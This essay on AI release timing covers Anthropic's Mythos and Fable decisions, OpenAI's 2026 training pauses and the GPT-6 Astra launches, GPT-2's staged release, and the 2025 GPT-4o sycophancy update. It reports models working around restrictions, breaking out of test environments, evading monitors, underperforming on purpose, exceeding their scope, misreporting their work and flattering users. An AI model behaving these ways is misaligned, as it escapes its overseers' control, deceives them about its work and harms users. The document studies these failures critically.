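One of Anthropic's commitments was to give the government early access to any model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Officials could test the model and its safeguards alongside Anthropic's engineers before a broad release. The company presented this as part of the approach in an executive order of 2 June, which it had discussed with the government for weeks. It also called for a "shared, voluntary" standard for all frontier developers. But Anthropic's cooperation followed an 18-day shutdown, so it may not have been entirely voluntary.

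Review of this kind can reduce the pressure to rush. If officials hold every company's model for the same three weeks, no company falls behind by waiting, and all of them can use the time for slow tests. A review that delays only one company increases that pressure, because its competitors can launch models or keep selling them in the meantime, as when GPT-5.5 stayed on sale while Fable was offline.

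Outsiders could not see how the government reached its decisions. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) summarizes a TechCrunch article of 9 July about the lack of transparency in the government's approval of Fable and OpenAI's Sol. If officials do not publish their reasons, other developers cannot learn what to fix, and outsiders cannot tell whether a decision was based on safety or political favour. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

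An unpredictable reviewer may also discourage candour. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. If you "describe your product as a munition in every press release", he wrote, a government will eventually believe it. He was criticising Anthropic's marketing, but other companies could conclude that they should write shorter system cards.

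### Publicity, computing power and the stock market

Girnus's remark also fits a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April because calling a model too dangerous to release is good advertising. Anthropic probably enjoyed the publicity, which is unlikely to have hurt the funding round that valued the company at $965 billion in late May. But this doesn't show that Anthropic would have released the model otherwise. Advertising would not have required a real danger, and some of the danger was verifiably real, because the developers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had to repair actual flaws. Advertising also doesn't explain why Anthropic later released Fable with filters that annoyed its customers.

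Scarce computing power is a more serious alternative explanation. White House officials were worried about it, and Mythos Preview was expensive, at $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. *Behold Mythos!* gives Fable's prices as $10 and $50. When Fable came back in July, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after a week they had to pay for it separately. A company without enough computers for a public launch could say it was waiting for safety reasons, and for a while outsiders would be unable to tell whether that was true.

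The June releases help to separate these explanations. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so answering a question should take about as much computing power with either. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everybody but Mythos 5 only to organizations it trusted. The danger of hacking can explain that difference, but a shortage of computers cannot. In October Anthropic expanded its scheme for security professionals into three levels of access, each requiring them to apply and qualify, so it was still restricting the dangerous abilities according to who wanted them. The evidence for April is weaker. Anthropic did offer up to $100 million of free use, which is odd for a company short of capacity, but a public launch would probably have needed far more capacity.

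Anthropic's plan to go public might have influenced when the restriction ended. According to The Next Web, Anthropic filed confidentially for a public listing on 1 June and OpenAI followed on 8 June, the day before Fable's release. Investors like to see a strong product on sale, and the two companies were competing to list first. The same article notes that this fits awkwardly with Anthropic's call, days earlier, for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's filing can hardly have prompted a launch that took weeks of outside testing to prepare. Anthropic's own filing is a more plausible influence, though a listing also makes a public failure more damaging, and Kahn thought the government's order might put investors off. Bove's suggestion that the listing gave Anthropic a reason to make peace with the White House quickly is more plausible than the idea that it determined the launch date.

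The case that safety was the main reason is therefore good for the April decision but much weaker for the June date. Nobody has reported an earlier launch plan, a final test that Fable had to pass, or an executive's order to release it that week. If Anthropic had published its release conditions in April, outsiders could have checked in June whether it had met them.

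## OpenAI's pauses and the GPT-6 Astra releases, 2026

In 2026, OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models several times, postponed one launch by some weeks and cancelled another, citing safety each time. Competition had probably brought GPT-5.2's launch forward a year earlier, but the recorded changes of plan in 2026 held releases back. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, so it matters whether the company set its conditions in advance and kept to them.

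### A model that only employees used

OpenAI's first pause involved an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. Around May, the company announced that this model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In July, OpenAI reported that when employees began using the model under supervision, it often kept trying after it met a restriction, and sometimes found a way round. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user. Each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access because its tests had not caught this behaviour.

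Staff then built new tests from the failures they had seen. They found that models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained this one to remember them better. They also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it until the user has reviewed it. When they replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

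This is the clearest case so far of learning that changed a schedule. OpenAI found a fault through use, stopped, fixed what it could, and tested the fix before resuming. It doesn't say how long the pause lasted or how many failures there were, and it admits that the replays could not reproduce the original sessions exactly. But OpenAI probably wasn't just trying to look good, since it disclosed that its model had escaped a restricted environment.

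OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It does support giving people access in stages, but it is no argument for a public launch, because only OpenAI's own employees had access. Internal use also has effects outside the company. In one incident, staff told the model to share a result only internally, but it posted the result to a public contest. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already copied the method, and so had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 when another company tested it on the same contest.

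The lesson also spread too slowly within OpenAI. In July, other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, along with four other services that Fortune (2026) does not name. OpenAI later acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused its monitoring on internal use and on training runs for its best models, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It also said that the safeguards on its public products, which it had apparently not applied to the test, would have prevented the breach.

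### From the breach to the launch of Astra

OpenAI was then preparing GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model. Astra was not involved in the breach, but the breach delayed it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason or condition it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | To secure its research systems |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Astra might be "Critical" for hacking |
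| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold | It wanted more evidence of alignment |
| 28 August | Restarted that run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and announced its release | It judged the safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra | Selected organizations came first |
| About 20 September | Paused training again | A model had reached the internet |
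| Late September | Cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had failed alignment tests |
| 1 October | Resumed training | It had repaired the flaws it found |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra | It had applied its strongest safeguards yet |

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on models it meant to release. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. A model reaches Critical, the level above High in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

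A test result clearly affected the work in August. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had decided "last night", after several days of tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out the Critical level. By then it was already pausing the Astra work that did not meet the new rules. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its "plans to delay the release" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks. In April, Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, restricting its release but not its development.

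On 1 September, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the breach and extra safety work had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks". Neither the spokesperson nor the official gave the original launch date, and the official was relying on what OpenAI had told the government. But the official spoke almost four weeks before the launch, so OpenAI did not invent the delay afterwards to make the launch look careful.

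OpenAI wrote that the pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If OpenAI had no spare computers, ten weeks of such work would take about twelve, so the monitoring would delay it every ten weeks by as much as the pause did once. In the terms of *Decoding Intentions*, the monitoring is an instalment cost.

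### Whether OpenAI met its own conditions

OpenAI restarted work in stages rather than all at once after a fixed number of days, and it appears to have checked each piece of work against a requirement. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra tasks were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety work first. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it was still holding back some small experimental runs.

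The condition for restarting the largest run was less exact. In mid-August, OpenAI said it wanted to assess the model's behaviour, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. Ten days later it restarted the run, saying it had put new safety and security requirements in place. It never published how much evidence of alignment would be enough, so outsiders can't tell whether it met its own standard. The run was for future versions of Astra, so restarting it was not a step towards the September launch.

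For the launch, OpenAI published some evidence that its safeguards were sufficient. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra did not try in any.

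The improvement is large, but zero is less reassuring than it sounds, because it depends on the number of runs. If there had been 100 (an invented number), a model that attacked 3 per cent of the time would still have had about a one in twenty chance of a perfect record:

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$$

Many people would soon be giving Astra tasks, so even a much lower rate could matter.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could do so without detection, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage that the monitors missed. OpenAI pointed out that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that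 Astra broke fewer rules overall. This is a fair defence, but monitoring was one of the main safeguards OpenAI relied on for the launch, and it had become less reliable for Astra, the model that most needed it.

When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were good enough, it was also still attacking them with its newest automated tools. It finished new rounds of this testing by the launch two days later. If the last round had found a serious problem, OpenAI would have had little time to retrain the model, though it could have narrowed access.

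OpenAI judged all of this itself, under a framework that it had been rewriting since at least mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Revising the framework made sense because the old version did not cover everything that had gone wrong, but it is harder to hold a company to a standard while it is changing that standard.

The release was only partly gradual. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations got the model first, and paying customers and developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI could learn little from the first group in that time. It was more careful with Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, which it gave only to a small group of testers. It planned to widen that access once it was confident of the balance between defensive use and misuse.

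### The same week as Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day OpenAI announced Astra's rating and two days before Astra came out. OpenAI had probably expected Anthropic's release. According to Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums*, people online were already claiming on 18 August that Anthropic was testing a successor to Fable 5 on some accounts. So by late August, OpenAI had a commercial reason not to delay Astra further.

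The dates do not show that OpenAI acted on that reason. Nobody has reported that OpenAI planned a later date for Astra and then moved it up, and the only reported change of plan delayed the launch. Astra could equally have influenced Anthropic's timing, because Anthropic had known since 7 August that Astra was late and may have wanted to launch first. OpenAI also could not have prepared Astra's safeguards and system card in two days. At most, the release of Fable 5.1 might have determined whether OpenAI released Astra that week or the next. Another week would have been useful, since OpenAI was only just finishing its last round of attacks on the safeguards.

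### Eleven days in September

OpenAI had another escape in September, about three weeks after it restarted its largest run, when one of its research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. In August, OpenAI had judged its security good enough and had written that it designed its new controls so that no single compromise could give a model such access. It is unclear from the reports whether the model that escaped belonged to the restarted run.

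OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported at the time that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. This time OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out. In a statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said the agents had escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with one another when they should have been isolated. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut the training systems off from the internet and resumed training on 1 October.

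One of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool widely used in web software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. They have since released one. The pause therefore made some software safer for people outside OpenAI.

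OpenAI had a better basis for resuming than in August because it had made a determined attempt to defeat its own defences. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models as the attackers. OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit.

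No outsider has confirmed the repairs. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but they had not checked. The review took place too early to be evidence against the October repairs, but it does suggest that outsiders can find weaknesses the company has missed.

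### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the company canceled the launch after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about the work it had done.

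GPT-6.1 Astra offers more direct evidence than any earlier release that a test could stop a launch. OpenAI had planned to release it in a particular month but cancelled it after it failed its tests, even though the company was competing hard with Anthropic for business customers. A bad test result for GPT-4o would only have changed which version came out on the planned day, and Anthropic had never announced a date for a public release of Claude Mythos Preview.

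Still, OpenAI gave up less by this decision than it would have by cancelling GPT-6 Astra, because customers had received that model only weeks before and could go on using it. The faults were also bad for business, since a company that pays an AI agent to do its accounts does not want it to exceed its instructions or misreport what it has done. A firm that cared only about sales might also have held back the October release. OpenAI may have had no quick way to fix the faults by then, because it had just paused the reinforcement learning that it would normally use to correct such behaviour.

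OpenAI still released a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) compares the next version's prices with those of GPT-6.1 Sol. The smaller model may have passed the tests, or OpenAI may have accepted faults in it that would be more dangerous in a stronger model. Either would be reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell which happened without the test results for both models.

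### Seven weeks to a replacement

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation became public. OpenAI had resumed training 47 days before the release, and testing must have taken some of that time. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the models mainly as better and cheaper tools for professional work.

The system card contains mixed evidence on whether OpenAI had fixed the two faults that led it to cancel GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the blogger who also writes as thezvi, quotes the card's main findings. On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. This is close to one of those faults. GPT-6.2 Astra may be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, but it is worse than GPT-6 Astra, which customers already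 had.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that this makes unchanged scores a bad sign. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 30 per cent of tests and misbehaves in 7 per cent of all tests, it misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it does not recognize a test. If its successor recognizes 60 per cent of tests and also misbehaves in 7 per cent of all tests, that rate rises to 17.5 per cent. Real models are not this simple, and a model that recognizes a test may not change its behaviour. But similar scores on the two Astra models are weaker evidence of similar behaviour than they appear.

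OpenAI disclosed these findings itself and took some further precautions. For instance, after the models became easier to trick, it adjusted which high-risk requests they would refuse. It also acknowledged that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first publicly released model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz praised the admission but doubted that the added monitoring would be enough when it mattered most.

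Bloomberg notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and may have enjoyed drawing attention away from its competitor. But there is no report that it had planned another date, and seven weeks is a plausible time to improve an existing model, so the timing alone is weak evidence of the motive. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 with a known weakness in honest reporting is more concerning, because a similar weakness was part of the reason the model's predecessor was stopped.

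### Calls to pace the frontier

Between Astra's launch and the September pause, industry leaders began to argue openly about the pace of AI development. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Of these, Anthropic committed to only the first without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Three days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

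Amodei and Altman in effect admitted that competition affects how fast their companies move. If either thought his company could slow down for long without unacceptable consequences, he would not need an agreement with the other. Anthropic had made the same argument in February, when it withdrew its promise to pause alone. The admission is more credible because it undermines the companies' claim to control their own schedules.

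But all three men had an interest in what they said. An agreement to slow down would tend to preserve the positions of the leading companies and would most hurt a company trying to catch up, as Meta was. The claim that no company can slow down alone also excuses those that don't. Zuckerberg's example is self-serving too, but it is a real objection, and OpenAI's conduct supports it. OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a model without any agreement from Anthropic. However, the pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, and the cancelled model had a replacement within two months. This shows that a leading company can stop for weeks, but it is poor evidence that one could stop for a year.

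Coordination also requires each company to find out quickly when the others stop, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, after the two weeks were over, so no competitor could have joined in. It resumed training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October, so for 22 days a competitor relying on public statements would have thought it was still paused. Evaluators inside the companies could prevent such delays, but only if they were free to tell the other companies when training stopped and started.

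## Whether the learning rationale came after the decisions

Some critics who call OpenAI's learning rationale post hoc mean that the company made it up to excuse launches it had already carried out. OpenAI's own publications refute this. Others mean that OpenAI has long believed in learning from use but has set its release dates for other reasons, a charge that is much harder to answer.

### From GPT-2 to the 2025 doctrine

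In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse. It released only a version about a twelfth of the size. OpenAI called this an experiment, admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

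MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI revised its stance in May 2019 and adopted what it called a staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions, giving people time to "evaluate the impacts of release after each stage". The second version came out that month, the third in August and the full model in November. OpenAI released them all for free, so revenue played no visible part.

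A year later, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through its API, it put revenue first. Asked why it was releasing a commercial product, OpenAI (2020) answered that such products were "one of the ways to make sure we have enough funding to succeed", then added that it would work with partners to see what problems arose in real use. Funding was also its first reason for selling access instead of publishing the model, followed by the difficulty of running such a large model and the ability to respond to misuse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported both the revenue and the learning rationales at the time. In a 2024 account of the decision, OpenAI still quoted funding before misuse.

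By March 2022, OpenAI had begun to put learning first among its reasons for deployment. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) opens by claiming that deployment had taught the company "far more than would have been possible through research alone". OpenAI acknowledged that safety and revenue can conflict, because stronger systems often take longer to evaluate, "foreclosing immediate opportunities for profit". It promised to invest in safety research even when the two conflict.

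In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the company's planned approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". It said its cap on shareholders' returns guarded against the temptation to deploy something catastrophic for profit. It also said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment, including "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits.

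In March 2025, OpenAI listed three aims of iterative deployment and did not mention revenue. The aims were to understand safety and misuse better, to give society time to adapt, and to "put the benefits of AI into people's hands".

This sequence is limited evidence, because the 2020 page is about a commercial product and the 2025 text is about safety. But OpenAI had much more revenue at stake in 2025 than in 2020, when it had just started selling access. A full explanation of why it releases models would have to include revenue, as its 2020 explanation did.

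### Brundage's objection

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, helped write both the GPT-2 post and the 2022 lessons. He objected to a passage in the 2025 text where OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single jump. On that view, a company can only practise for the jump, by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI says it took this approach with GPT-2 but adopted iterative deployment because it now expects gradual progress.

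In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports that Brundage praised most of the text but thought this passage rewrote history. He said OpenAI's incremental release of GPT-2, with lessons shared at each step, was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He wrote that none of the caution came from expecting a sudden jump to AGI. He also feared that the passage set up a burden of proof under which people worried about a model need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" and the company will "otherwise, just keep shipping".

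OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, but it seems to have edited the passage. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi quotes what looks like an earlier version, in which OpenAI wrote that it "didn't release" GPT-2 and called the caution "disproportionate". The current text has "initially didn't release" and "outsized". These edits make the passage more accurate and a little kinder, but they keep the contrast that Brundage disputed. It is unclear why OpenAI made them.

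The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI's stated worries about GPT-2 were spam, fake news and impersonation, none of which depended on a sudden jump to AGI. OpenAI was also practicing iterative deployment, though not under that name. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published that August, it wrote that findings from its research partners, or malicious use of the third version, could change its plan to release the full model.

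OpenAI's version has some basis, though. In February 2019 it hoped its experiment would serve as a case study for harder decisions later, which does sound like practice. "100% consistent" is also too strong, because OpenAI worked out part of the plan after making the initial decision. It didn't announce the stages until three months after it first withheld the model.

The dispute affects how fast a company that believes in iterative deployment should move. If GPT-2's nine-month staged release was an early example of iterative deployment, a company can follow the doctrine by holding back a model until it has studied the previous one. If the staged release was a mistake that the doctrine corrected, holding back starts to look like an error. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be offering "potential future justifications"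 for falling below its past safety standards.

OpenAI has a good reason to move faster with a chatbot than with GPT-2. Anybody could download GPT-2, so the company could never take it back, whereas it can restrict or switch off a model that runs on its own servers. But some effects of a launch would outlast a withdrawal. thezvi argues that ChatGPT mattered mainly as a "starting gun" for spending on AI, and switching it off a week later would not have stopped that spending.

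### What OpenAI had written before ChatGPT

OpenAI had published its argument for learning from use by June 2020, more than two years before it launched ChatGPT, so it cannot have invented the argument to excuse that launch.

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019, a year before it started selling its models. This counts against the alternative view that it invented the learning rationale in 2020 to give its sales a public-spirited reason. OpenAI also listed revenue first among its reasons, which a company looking for a noble excuse would be unlikely to do.

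### Whether learning set any dates

Even a sincere reason stated in advance is post hoc if it had no effect on the decision. Learning could have affected a release date through a written plan, a condition for stopping, or findings that changed what the company did next.

GPT-2 comes closest to passing all of these tests. OpenAI promised a review after six months and delivered it on time. Four research institutions were studying questions that OpenAI had listed publicly, such as whether people would believe the model's text and whether terrorists could exploit it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, other developers released larger models that autumn, but the company kept to its staged release to give the field a complete test case. There is no sign that those larger models led OpenAI to release GPT-2 sooner.

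The findings on GPT-2 don't seem to have delayed the full model's release. In August, OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from The New York Times, and said that such results made it more cautious. By November, one partner had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but OpenAI judged it too inaccurate to use alone. OpenAI still released the full model on the schedule it had given in August, "in a few months".

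OpenAI argued that the last step added little. Readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. But the version before that had scored 6.07, so the last two steps together added more than four times as much as the last one alone. A company that compares each release only with the one before it can reach almost any level of risk through steps that all look small.

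Learning probably did affect how quickly OpenAI widened access to GPT-3. The company began with a private trial and reviewed each customer's application before it went live. It kept a waiting list for well over a year and said it ended the list after becoming more confident that it could detect misuse. It published no threshold for that confidence, so outsiders can't rule out that it was also waiting for more computers.

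In March 2022, OpenAI still listed "starting with a small user base" among its methods. In November it opened ChatGPT to everyone at once, though testers and developers had already used similar models. The doctrine had not changed between those months, but executives had come to fear a rival's chatbot.

The stopping condition from February 2023 was too vague to constrain OpenAI. OpenAI did not specify what evidence would show that the harms had begun to outweigh the benefits, or who would decide. It released GPT-4 within weeks, after months of testing but without the further delay that its forecasters had said would reduce acceleration. The internal pause of 2026 is a better example, when OpenAI restored access to a model only after building tests from the failures its staff had seen.

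### Misuse that OpenAI had not expected

Whatever determined its release dates, OpenAI did learn from how people used its models. Before selling access to GPT-3, it had worried most about political disinformation, and it built its early rules and monitoring around the dangers that researchers had predicted. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing the model, often for purposes other than disinformation, such as advertising dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies.

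As a safeguard, OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. When it tried longer answers with a small number of customers, it found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts spreading misleading content might be the greater risk.

OpenAI found that academic tests often failed to reflect the misuse it was seeing, so it built its own tests and filters. It used them to remove harmful material from later models' training data. It admitted that it had filtered GPT-3's data less aggressively because it first saw the model as a research project.

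These lessons are believable because they show that OpenAI's predictions were wrong, although it gave no breakdown of the hundreds of cases. They are good evidence that a company should let outsiders use a model before assuming it knows the dangers. But OpenAI learned them from customers it had approved, limited what those customers could build, and tested longer answers with only a few of them. The lessons therefore support gradual release more strongly than release to everyone.

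### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update was the latest of several since GPT-4o's launch. OpenAI makes such updates partly through reinforcement learning, using a reward that combines signals such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. This time it added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

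Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's mathematics, coding and conversation, and safety tests aimed mainly at malicious users. Experts also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Most of the automated results looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model.

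Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody flagged it by name in this round, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI had to choose between its testers' vague doubts and its users' approval, and it decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the numbers over the testers.

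| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Started the rollout |
| Friday 25 | Finished the rollout |
| Sunday 27 | Recognized the problem and changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI already had much of the relevant information, although this looks like an excellent case for learning from public use because a fault that got past the tests became obvious within days. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the company's published rules for model behaviour have an entire section against sycophancy. OpenAI had also written in August 2024 that it meant to study users' emotional reliance on GPT-4o, but eight months later that research was still not part of the release process.

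A bigger trial would not necessarily have helped, because adding users reduces only random error. Suppose 52 per cent of users prefer the more flattering of two answers. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the result could be luck. With a million, the margin shrinks to a tenth of a point. OpenAI could then be certain that users prefer flattery, but it would know no more about whether flattery is good for them.

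Learning from use can make a model worse. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) warns that when developers train new models on signals from how people used old ones, users' choices act as a hidden reward that can conflict with safety training. The thumbs-up signal seems to have had roughly this effect, although OpenAI chose it deliberately and could remove it.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' judgement, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Most importantly, it promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them exactly and A/B tests looked good.

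Some evidence suggests that OpenAI kept the last promise. In 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns about honesty and staying within instructions, the kind of decision it had said it would make. But by December 2025, Sam Altman was again calling for better use of user signals.

### Real learning as a by-product

The best defence of OpenAI begins with faults that no test would have found. Some are so rare that they appear only over millions of conversations, and others depend on how people choose to use a model, which a laboratory can't easily study before they start using it that way. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year before.

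OpenAI also argues that society needs time to adapt. In 2023 it wrote that gradual change lets people and institutions understand the technology and "put regulation in place". If two companies' models improve at the same rate in private, the company that releases one every six months gives the public bigger shocks than the company that releases one every month. This argument supports frequent releases even if the developer learns nothing from them.

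But frequent releases only divide the change into smaller steps. They don't give schools or parliaments more time to deal with the total change, and they leave less time if each launch attracts money that speeds up the next. Trager told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when each release differs only slightly from the last, and that some of OpenAI's systems may differ a lot.

The best objection to the learning rationale is that a company can learn from a release without having timed it for that purpose. A restaurant learns from its customers' complaints every night, but it opens on Friday because the rent is due. The lessons are a by-product and would not explain why it opened before the kitchen was ready. Similarly, if OpenAI would have launched a model on the same day even if it expected to learn nothing, then learning was not the reason for the date.

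By that test, learning probably did not determine the date of ChatGPT's launch, and there is no sign that it determined GPT-5.2's. It had more influence on access to GPT-3 and on the internal model that OpenAI paused in 2026. Even when learning is only a by-product of a release, users benefit if the company studies what went wrong. But a company that wants credit for choosing a release date in order to learn has to show that it was willing to choose a different date.

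### A schedule set by learning

A developer that timed its releases to learn from them would write down its questions before setting the launch date. For the sycophancy update, one question might have been whether the new reward made the model agree with people who were wrong. Written questions can't cover everything, as the advertisements for dubious medicines showed, so the developer would also need staff to look for faults that nobody had predicted.

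It would then set a minimum period of observation before the next release. The number of conversations is rarely the obstacle. To be 95 per cent confident that a fault affects less than a fraction $p$ of conversations, reviewers must check about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

conversations at random and find no cases. For a fault in one conversation out of 100,000, that means 300,000 conversations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. If each had one conversation a week, the service would produce that many in about six minutes. The period should instead depend on how slowly the harm develops and how long people need to study it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

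Staging also works only if the developer can control access between stages. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, but somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later.

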